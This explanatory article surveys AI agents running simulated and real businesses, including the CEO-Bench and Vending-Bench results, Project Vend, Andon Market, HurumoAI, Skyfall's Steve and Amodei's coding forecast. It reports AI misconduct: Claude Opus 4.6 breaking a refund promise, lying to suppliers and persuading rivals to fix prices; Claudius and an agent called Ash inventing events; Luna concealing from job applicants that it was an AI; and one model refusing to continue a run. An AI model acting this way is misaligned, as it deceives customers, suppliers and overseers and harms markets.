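Some of the extra 3,334 arrive quickly. A customer subscribes if the product seems better than the minimum they expect at that price. A lower price lowers that minimum, so more of the people who see an advertisement sign up.

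Others arrive later, through the company's reputation. The simulator measures a customer's satisfaction as the gap between the quality the customer experiences and the minimum. The price cut widens this gap at once, but the simulator blends each day's figure with the past:

stored satisfaction = λ × yesterday's stored satisfaction + (1 − λ) × today's gap

If λ is 0.9 and the gap widens by 10 points, stored satisfaction has risen by 1 point after one day, 6.5 after ten and 9.6 after thirty. Satisfied customers improve the company's reputation a little each day, and a better reputation brings in more people for each dollar of advertising.

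New subscribers can also hurt the result because they increase the company's computing use. If total use exceeds what the company has rented, quality drops for everyone. Customers who would have stayed at $25 may then cancel, but only at their next renewal.

Other events affect the same figures. The expected number of new prospects is roughly this product:

new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the company's posts × demand surges × (advertising + referrals)

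If a price cut raises reputation by 10 percent while the season lowers demand by 10 percent, the number of new prospects falls by 1 percent (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). An agent that looked only at new prospects would conclude that the price cut had not helped. A competitor might also raise customers' expectations in the same month, and economic figures arrive late. The agent could offer the discount to one group of customers and compare it with another, but reputation spreads between related groups, so the second group would change too.

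### The June results

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Their June 2026 results for ten models were:

| Model | Bankrupt runs out of three | Best final cash | Average days survived | Longest run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | $27.8 million | 500 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $21.3 million | 334 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $390,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | $98,000 | 343 | 500 |
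| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | $70,000 | 282 | 500 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | None | 215 | 324 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | None | 154 | 226 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | None | 145 | 231 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | None | 114 | 176 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | None | 28 | 37 |

For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It finished with $15.76 million.

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* adds a result for Claude Fable 5, a newer model from the American company Anthropic. Its best run ended with $47.15 million, which put three models above the fixed-rule program. But one of its three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two, so Fable 5's score was partly another model's work.

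The June ranking also used each model's best run, and results varied widely between runs. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 was the only model to finish above $1 million more than once. Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million in one run but ended the other two with no more cash than it started with. GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million once and went bankrupt twice.

Averages give a different ranking. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, GPT-5.5 averaged $7.1 million and Opus 4.8 less than $10 million, both well below the program. Fable 5 averaged at least $16 million even if its aborted run counts as zero. The owner of a real company can't run it three times and keep the best result, so the average and the risk of bankruptcy matter more than the maximum.

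Chen and colleagues also published standard deviations for the days survived, but some can't be right. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 154 days over three runs, the longest of which lasted 226, so its standard deviation must be at least 51, but the published figure is 37.

### The July revision

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues revised the paper. It now reports that three models finished above $1 million: Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. None reached the fixed-rule program's score. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, about a quarter of its June figure.

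The program scored $15.76 million both times, so the models' results must have fallen. A change to a part of the simulator that did not affect the program seems more likely than chance, because both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 went from far above the program to below it. Chance could still explain some of the fall, given how much the June runs varied. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol can't explain it, because each model runs its own copy of the company.

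One candidate is the usage quota, the limit on how much each subscriber can use the product. In the July rules, a quota that is too small scales down the customer's whole experience of quality "rather than subtracting a fixed penalty". This wording suggests that earlier rules did subtract a fixed penalty. An agent could then have set tiny quotas, saved most of the computing cost and kept charging for subscriptions. If the program's quotas were already large enough for its customers, the change would lower the agents' scores and leave the program's unchanged. This is only an inference from the wording, and other changes could have had the same effect.

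The July figures are better to use because they replaced the June ones. But a new version of the simulator or new models could change the ranking again.

### How the fixed-rule program earned its money

The program sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and targets the same group of customers throughout. Each day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group and $200 on general improvements. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It increases spending on operations as subscriber numbers grow and adjusts computing capacity by at most one step a week. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising until cash recovers. It never pays for market research, negotiates with large customers or reads complaints.

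The people who wrote these rules knew things that the agents didn't. The program advertises on the channel that the simulator's own table lists as best for its chosen group, while the agents have to estimate the best channel from past sales. An agent that picked among the five channels at random would put about 20 percent of its advertising money in the best one, and most of the models did worse than that.

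The researchers also tried 24 combinations of prices, target groups and spending levels for the program and kept the most profitable. They ran these trials on random seed 42, the same seed they used for the models. A seed is a number that determines a simulation's random events, so they chose the program's settings under the same random events that they used for the comparison. A fairer comparison would choose the settings on one seed and test them on another.

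Still, the program's result shows that a fixed policy could earn $15.76 million in the simulation. The agents had every tool the program used and could have followed the same policy, but they had to discover it during the run, when their mistakes counted against their results.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a near-perfect strategy could finish with about $2.2 billion, far more than any program has scored so far. They take $6.69 billion in possible revenue, add the initial $1 million, subtract $2.16 billion in costs, and multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost customers. But this plan starts all ten kinds of research project on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, and NovaMind starts with only $1 million. The researchers call the estimate approximate and do not claim that anyone could carry out the plan. The $15.76 million is a more useful target because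 a program has reached it.

### What the better runs had in common

The most successful models kept adjusting their plans as conditions changed. Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting spending. This kept the company in business for all 500 days in every run, but the best final balance was only $390,000. Too much caution hurts results in CEO-Bench because the company has to pay for growth before it earns anything. In July, the balance in Fable 5's best run was down to about $626,000 by day 30.

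Some agents wrote sophisticated analyses of the kind a company might assign to an analyst, and they had the authority to act on the results. On day 77, Opus 4.8 built a small simulation of NovaMind and projected the company's cash up to 26 weeks ahead under four scenarios, from disastrous to optimistic. GPT-5.5 searched its past negotiations to estimate what large customers would pay. It had lost 403 of the 413 prospects in one group after offering them prices that averaged about $40.

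The better models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also put almost 90 percent of their development money into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 10 percent for Kimi K2.6 and 43 percent for the remaining models. Competitors catch up more quickly with general improvements. When one of them launches a better product, customers' expectations can rise by 20 to 50 percent of the improvement that NovaMind has built up.

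Chen and colleagues also found that the stronger models planned more and noticed competitors sooner, but they measured both crudely. They measured planning by counting how often a model wrote the word "if", and noticing competitors by how soon the word "competitor" appeared in its files after a rival's first improvement. A model that wrote more would do better on both. The models' cash forecasts are better evidence, because the researchers could compare each forecast with the actual balance four weeks later. The stronger models made smaller errors on average.

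The software used to run a model also affects its results. When the researchers ran models through Claude Code and Codex, programming tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents took fewer actions and ended with less money. The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, written for software work, were responsible. A poor score may therefore reflect the tools as much as the model.

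### Vending-Bench and price fixing

Andon Labs, a start-up that has also put agents in charge of real shops, released a simpler test called Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, restocks the machine and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended below $500. In another run, a model decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

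A second version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. Chen and colleagues cite an average of about $5,700 for Fable 5 over five runs, or about 11 times its starting cash. This is close to the 12.6 times it reached in its best CEO-Bench run in July. However, a vending machine can make steady profits once the agent has found good suppliers and products, while NovaMind has to lose money for weeks before its investments pay off.

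Chen and colleagues also criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because the model may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. In CEO-Bench, fixed formulas determine almost all outcomes, including how much a large customer will pay.

The conversations in Vending-Bench reveal behaviour that formulas would hide. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had averaged about $8,000. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with several competing agents, it persuaded its rivals to match its prices. These tactics helped its balance, so a higher score in Vending-Bench does not necessarily mean better management.

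Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, and it might behave differently with real customers. But in the United States, a chief executive who agreed on prices with competitors could go to prison. CEO-Bench can't test whether an agent would try to fix prices, because the competitor is a formula that raises customers' expectations.

### What NovaMind leaves out

All the CEO-Bench runs used seed 42. Repeating a run on the same seed shows how much a model's decisions vary, but not whether its strategy would work in a different economy. Testing more seeds would be fairly cheap. The best Opus 4.8 run cost $213 in model usage fees, so one run on each of ten other seeds would cost roughly $2,000.

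Chen and colleagues compared the models with a program but not with people, so the scores don't show whether the models are better or worse than human managers. An experienced software executive might make $100 million at NovaMind or go bankrupt by day 200. The Cambridge experiment did have human players, though they were students and bankers rather than people who ran car companies.

NovaMind also has no employees. Meetings take up most of a real chief executive's time, but an agent running NovaMind has none to attend. A formula turns its development spending into product improvements, so it never has to recruit an engineer or settle a dispute between departments. YC-Bench, a similar simulation of a start-up, includes employees and a payroll. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model specialist advisers whose recommendations conflict. Its test is also called CEO-Bench,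 and the training-data company Turing has a test called CEO Bench. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes Turing's version as a test of financial and operational work that uses more than 1,100 files from a fictional "sleep brand". Scores from the three tests that share the name are not comparable.

The simulation represents the product only as a quality score. Chen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing what the product does. Liang similarly thought product strategy was hard for a machine to check.

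The simulation leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. It also has no board, so the agent acts alone within the limits of its tools, and nobody can reject its plan or replace it. A human chief executive who spent more than a third of the company's money in the first month, as Fable 5 did, would probably have to explain the spending to investors and might have to change course before it paid off.

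Scoring only the final cash rewards some decisions that would make little sense in a real company. In its best June run, Opus 4.8 stopped investing partway through, cut expenses and let the number of customers fall to zero. It still finished with $27.8 million, the second-highest score of any model. This is sensible when the simulation ends on day 500, but a real company with no customers is worth little more than its bank balance. A buyer might pay more for a company with half the cash and thousands of subscribers about to renew. Adding the expected value of future subscriptions to the score would reduce the incentive to run the company down.

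NovaMind may be harder to run than a real company in one respect. A real chief executive could call customers who had left and ask them why. The agent can read complaints and buy research on a group of customers, but it can't question a customer who has cancelled, so some of its mistakes may come from the design of the test.

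## AI agents in charge of small real businesses

Since 2025 several companies have let AI agents run businesses with real customers, who bargain, joke and occasionally lie to the agent. One of the agents also had human staff. The businesses have lost real money, though in small amounts, and the agents have had to deal with things that the simulations left out.

### Project Vend's first month

In early 2025 Anthropic let an agent run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

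Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the messaging service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. People from Andon Labs, the start-up that created Vending-Bench, restocked the shelves. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

The shop lost money. One customer jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold many of the cubes for less than it had paid. It also missed a profitable sale when another customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

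Claudius also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. To break even on those sales, it had to set list prices at least a third above cost. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

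After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff. In its notes, it then described a meeting with them that never took place, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It went back to normal after that. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but it thought better tools and models could fix many of the failures.

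### An AI chief executive for the shop

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost. People still checked every purchase, because Claudius could not make payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

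One of the most effective changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to look up the price and delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

The experimenters also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set sales targets and decided whether to grant requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspected that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

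Cash wrote like an executive but was not reliable at the work. In one message it gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but understated the remaining gap by $63.55. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours, until the experimenters changed the agents' instructions.

Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. Suppose a shopkeeper accepts 20 percent of bad requests and passes them to a manager who also accepts 20 percent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of bad requests get past both, but if they fall for exactly the same requests, 20 percent do. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

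Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought the following January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to act as a guard. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had become the real chief executive, based on a vote it had seen no evidence of. People had to step in each time. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they too found ways to get goods for free.

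### Andon Market

On 1 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent named Luna. The lab took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna chose the products, set the prices and interviewed about 20 job applicants by voice call. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive.

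Published accounts disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* names Claude Opus 4.8. Both may be right for different months, since News Anyway reports that Luna ran on a third model, Claude Fable 5, at one point in July.

*On Running a Real Business*, a statement in Luna's name, describes how authority is divided between Luna and Andon Labs. In one week Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to the staff schedule, without asking anyone. It referred broken tools and uncertain strategic questions to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs. The lab bears the losses because it holds the lease, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, although the statement claims that Luna "owns" the outcome.

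The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which draws on reporting by Time. Time attributed the fall partly to lenient management, but one employee's lateness can't account for much of it. If the shop lost an hour's trade on 17 occasions, it would have to earn more than $1,000 an hour for those losses to make up half of the $38,814 fall. Five months' rent would come to $37,500, but it is unclear whether the shop paid its rent from that balance.

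Luna made some comic mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on the shop floor. It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it could not get past the letter A in a menu of locations. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in.

Others cost sales. The Next Web describes two doctors who visited in June, when Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. They spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

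Luna's treatment of staff is harder to assess. One employee told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Another told Time that having an AI manager was "nauseating" but that he needed the work. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna tightened the staff rules after security cameras showed an employee looking at a phone, and that it set women's pay $2 an hour below a man's. The pay gap would be serious if confirmed, but there were only three employees, so it could have had another cause, such as experience.

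### How Luna came to dismiss a worker

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Under the handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. At that rate, the employee would have been late three times in about four shifts. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and told the employee not to worry.

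Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported the dismissal for Time. The two Mint articles, which draw on Time's reporting and on logs from Andon Labs, give roughly this sequence:

1. Luna lost track of the handbook, and the lateness continued for months.
2. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the shop's rules.
3. Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal verbal warning.
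4. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
5. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The Next Web gives a milder account, in which Luna had issued warnings and arranged training for months. That is hard to reconcile with Luna's own statement at the third step that no earlier formal step was on file.

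Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted to Time that the question about fit was "leading". He had told Fortune (2026) that the lab's shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers", but in this case people reminded Luna of the rule, supplied the missing facts, hinted at the answer and then approved it. Luna's role was much closer to advising than to acting alone. California's law on automated dismissal will require a human check in some cases from July 2027, but that check will do little if the reviewer has already suggested the answer.

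Luna was still lenient after the dismissal. In July an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Fable 5, recorded "no issue".

### HurumoAI

The American journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025 to see whether a start-up could operate with AI agents as its staff. He described the experiment in his podcast, *Shell Game*, and in Wired magazine. The agents had names, voices and email accounts. One, Kyle Law, was the chief executive, and another, Ash Roy, was in charge of technology. They ran on Lindy, an agent-building service that offers models from several developers, so nobody can attribute the results to one model. Ratliff remained a co-founder and controlled the agents' instructions. The money at risk was mostly the cost of running the agents.

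The company's product was Sloth Surf, a website for people who want to waste time online. It browses for them and sends a summary so they can go back to work.

Ash once phoned Ratliff to report that user testing had finished and that the product's performance on mobile phones had improved by 40 percent, none of which had happened. The agents' memory system made such inventions worse. Each agent had a document that stored summaries of what it had said and done. If Ash invented a round of testing on a call, the summary of the call went into the document, and Ash would later read it as a record of a real event. Deleting the false entry would fix that case, but somebody had to notice it first.

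The agents also did little until a message or a scheduled reminder prompted them, and once started, they had trouble stopping. When Ratliff joked that the team's talk of hiking sounded like a company retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning one, which used up $30 of credit. He got better results from software that limited each agent to a fixed number of turns in a meeting, much as a rigid procedure had helped Claudius.

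The agents also struggled to supervise a human intern. A supervisor has to notice when work has not arrived, and an agent that waits for messages is badly suited to that. Sloth Surf reached the public as a working prototype, but HurumoAI had earned no revenue by May 2026.

### Skyfall AI and Steve

In July 2026, Skyfall AI invited owners of small software businesses to sell to it. It planned to spend up to $1 million on one business, have an AI control its pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and double its revenue within six months. People would only sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Skyfall is the new company of Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, who co-founded Maluuba, an AI company that Microsoft bought in 2017.

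On 9 November Skyfall announced that its system, Steve, was running three businesses it had bought:

| Business | Time under Steve | Result reported by Skyfall |
|---|---|---|
| First | More than two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7 percent |
| Second | More than two months | Monthly revenue 3 percent below its level at purchase |
| Third | One week | Too early to report |

The percentages come from *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). Skyfall gave Stanciuc the results before the launch. In its announcement, Skyfall says the first business grew 2.3 times and describes the second as stable after five years of decline. The announcement doesn't include starting revenues, purchase prices or profits, or mention any outside check of the figures.

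The starting revenues are missing, so growth of 127.7 percent could mean a rise from $1,000 a month to $2,277, or from $50,000 to $113,850. The combined revenue of the first two businesses rose by 62 percent if they started at the same size, but by only 9 percent if the second was ten times larger. Without profit figures, nobody outside Skyfall can tell whether Steve increased revenue by spending more on advertising than the advertising brought in.

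Some of the first business's growth may have come before Steve took over, because Skyfall measured it "over the last quarter" but says only that Steve had been running the business for "over two months". Buying three businesses also improved the chance that at least one would do well. If each had a 20 percent chance of doubling its revenue for reasons unrelated to Steve, there would be a 36 percent chance that at least one of the first two did.

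Steve is a group of agents with a coordinator. It uses a simulation of the business, written as a program, to forecast the effect of an action such as an advertising campaign. It then compares the forecast with the result and adjusts the simulation. Before Steve takes an action, a separate program checks it against ordered rules, including the owner's, and decides whether to run it, run it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. An owner could, for example, let Steve refund up to $30 without asking.

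The human owner also sets the goals and makes the decisions that Skyfall calls critical to the business. In July Skyfall had planned to leave people only legal and administrative duties, so Steve has less authority than first proposed. Skyfall nevertheless announced Steve as "the world's first AI CEO", a title NetDragon had given its software four years earlier.

Skyfall has disclosed one failure in some detail. During a website update, a growth agent gave a task to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Steve then changed its own rules so that the coordinator settles such disputes. Skyfall also planned to publish dashboards showing each business's figures and Steve's decisions, but these hide the businesses' names, so readers can't compare the figures with independent records.

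### Failures of memory, judgement and honesty

| Trial | Model | Money at stake | Decisions left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Stock and cash of an office shop | Little beyond physical work and supply | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Office shops in three cities | Approving purchases, stopping bad deals | Few loss-making weeks |
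| Andon Market | Several Claude models | $100,000, plus the lease | Reviewing the dismissal, stopping rule-breaking | Balance of $61,186 after five months |
| HurumoAI | Various | Mostly running costs | Ratliff's instructions and corrections | No revenue by May 2026 |
| Skyfall AI | Not named | Purchase prices undisclosed | Goals, permissions and major decisions | One business up, one slightly down, one too new |

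Luna lost the handbook through a failure of memory. The rule was in storage, and Luna applied it once somebody told it to look. The same kind of failure may explain why Claudius went back to offering discounts within days of giving them up. Better tools help, as the customer database and stock list did in Project Vend, but a newer model doesn't solve the problem by itself. If Mint is right about the model, Luna lost the handbook while running on Opus 4.8, which went 500 days without bankruptcy in every June run of CEO-Bench.

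An agent needs judgement to act well on the information it has. Claudius had information that nearly all of its customers were getting the discount, and Luna had information that the shop had opened 91 minutes late. Pricing improved in Project Vend's second phase, when sales at a loss became much rarer, but leniency has lasted longer. Anthropic suspects that the leniency comes from training models to be helpful, which makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson told Time that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless. That might end the leniency, but he was not sure people would like the result.

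A model that invents user tests misleads people, whether or not it intends to. Newer models may be less confused about the facts without being more honest. Anthropic's account of the second phase of Project Vend describes no repeat of the blue blazer episode, so inventions on that scale may have become less common. But Luna didn't say in its job advertisements that the manager was an AI, because it expected that disclosing this would put off good applicants. It told one applicant the truth when he remarked that he couldn't see its face. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) also lists false statements by Luna about the shop, though an AI wrote that summary. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any in Project Vend, lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench when that helped its balance.

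Even the improvements in Project Vend are hard to credit to the models, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same phase. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of asking for discounts.

### The missing comparison with a human manager

None of the four trials gave a similar business to a person at the same time. Andon Market lost money in its first five months, but many new shops do, and a human manager would also have had to sell candles in an expensive neighbourhood. The publicity also makes the comparison harder, since some customers came because an AI was running the shop and others, like the two doctors, wanted to test it. A human manager would have had fewer curious visitors and probably fewer pranks.

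Skyfall's results have the opposite problem. Revenue may rise after any change of owner because the new owner spends money or fixes something obvious, and a business bought after five years of decline may recover a little by chance. Nobody knows whether a competent person with the same budget would have done better or worse than Steve.

Petersson said that a human boss would have dismissed the late employee much sooner. He may be right, given what the handbook said, but many human managers put up with lateness for months. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven AI models, giving each the same facts so that the models could be compared. Giving those facts to experienced shop managers as well would cost little and would test Petersson's claim directly.

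A fair test of overall performance would be much more expensive. Researchers would have to assign similar shops at random to agents and people, with the same budgets and the same access to help. A common rule of thumb gives the number of shops needed:

shops in each group ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of monthly profit among similar shops, and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. If s is $5,000 and d is $2,000, each group needs 100 shops for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One trial is enough to show that an agent can recruit staff or forget its own rules, but a few trials cannot show how often agents do these things or whether people do them less often.

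### One-person companies

Many more businesses could delegate routine work to agents while their owners keep making the decisions. Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups, found that the share of new American start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24 percent in 2019 to about 36 percent in the first half of 2025. But the rise began before capable agents existed, and a single founder may still employ other people.

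The best-known recent case is Base44, which lets people build software by describing it. Its only founder, the Israeli programmer Maor Shlomo, relied heavily on AI to write the code. In June 2025, about six months after its launch, he sold it to the website company Wix for about $80 million. Base44 had eight employees by then, so it is better evidence that a small team can build a valuable product quickly than that one person can run a company alone.

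Others have only announced that they will try. In a pitch published by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, one founder proposes to buy existing software products, automate the work behind them and eventually build a billion-dollar company with one person in it. The pitch reports no results. Its plan resembles Skyfall's, as does its reasoning that a business with existing customers gives the agents something to run from the first day.

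Greg Spero gives a more modest account in *Build with Gemini XPRIZE · Submission kit*, a competition entry. He says that agents help him run a company's operations from end to end, with "a human hand on every send and every dollar". His evidence includes a payroll audit and testimonials from staff, so the company has workers besides its one owner. During the audit, a second check overturned several of the first check's conclusions and stopped a double payment of $5,807.40. Spero credits the AI's own process with catching the mistake, but he ordered the second check himself.

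## The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

In early 2025, while Maor Shlomo was using AI to write much of Base44's code, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of how much code AI would write. He gave a percentage and a deadline, which makes his forecast easier to check than Simon's, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

### What Amodei said

On 10 March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. According to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The first forecast was therefore due by 10 September 2025 and the second by 10 March 2026. The second is weaker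 because he said only that it "may" happen.

He also said programmers would still specify what the program is for, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to code other people had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these things. But he thought AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" too, and that the same would happen in every industry. He gave no date for that.

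Other forecasters allowed more time. According to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in spring 2025 that AI would generate 95 percent of code within five years, or by spring 2030.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a sceptical forecast in October 2025. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that Anthropic would reach 90 percent 9 to 15 months after Amodei's speech, between December 2025 and June 2026. The post also predicted that the milestone would matter less than it sounded. It offered a guess that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive, and a median date of around the start of 2032 for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company.

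### The figures companies have published

| Date | Company | AI share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code, approved by engineers |
| April 2026 | Snap | At least 65% | New code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code |
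| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the company's code |
| November 2026 | Yandex | 90% | New lines created with the help of AI |

The April 2026 figure for Google comes from *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026), which does not explain the counting method. Jacobs supplies the earlier Google figures and those for Microsoft and Snap. The figure for Yandex, a Russian technology company, comes from Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*. There may be no newer figure for Google, because Pichai said in October 2026 that the share was no longer relevant there, according to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido* (Fraga, 2026). Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

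Anthropic's figures matter most because Amodei knows that company best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its programming agent, Claude Code. The September 2026 figure comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies write one more carefully than they speak in interviews. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and that no outsider has verified several of the company's internal metrics. A high figure also helps Anthropic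 advertise Claude Code, which it sells.

### Whether the forecast came true

Amodei has claimed success more than once. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Many news articles repeated the "absolutely true" remark without this qualification.

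Redwood Research concluded that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines at the time, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders cannot check it. It is consistent with what Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, told the American broadcaster NPR that month. He said Claude Code wrote "most code", but he would not give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025). Three months later, Cherny said AI wrote all of his own code, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026).

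The verdict depends on whose code the forecast covered:

| What Amodei may have meant | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of code on some Anthropic teams | 10 September 2025 | Probably true by October 2025 |
| 90% of merged code at Anthropic | 10 September 2025 | False, at about 50% in October 2025 and over 80% in May 2026 |
| 90% of code everywhere | 10 September 2025 | False, and probably still false in late 2026 |
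| Essentially all code at Anthropic | 10 March 2026 | False for the company, true for some engineers |

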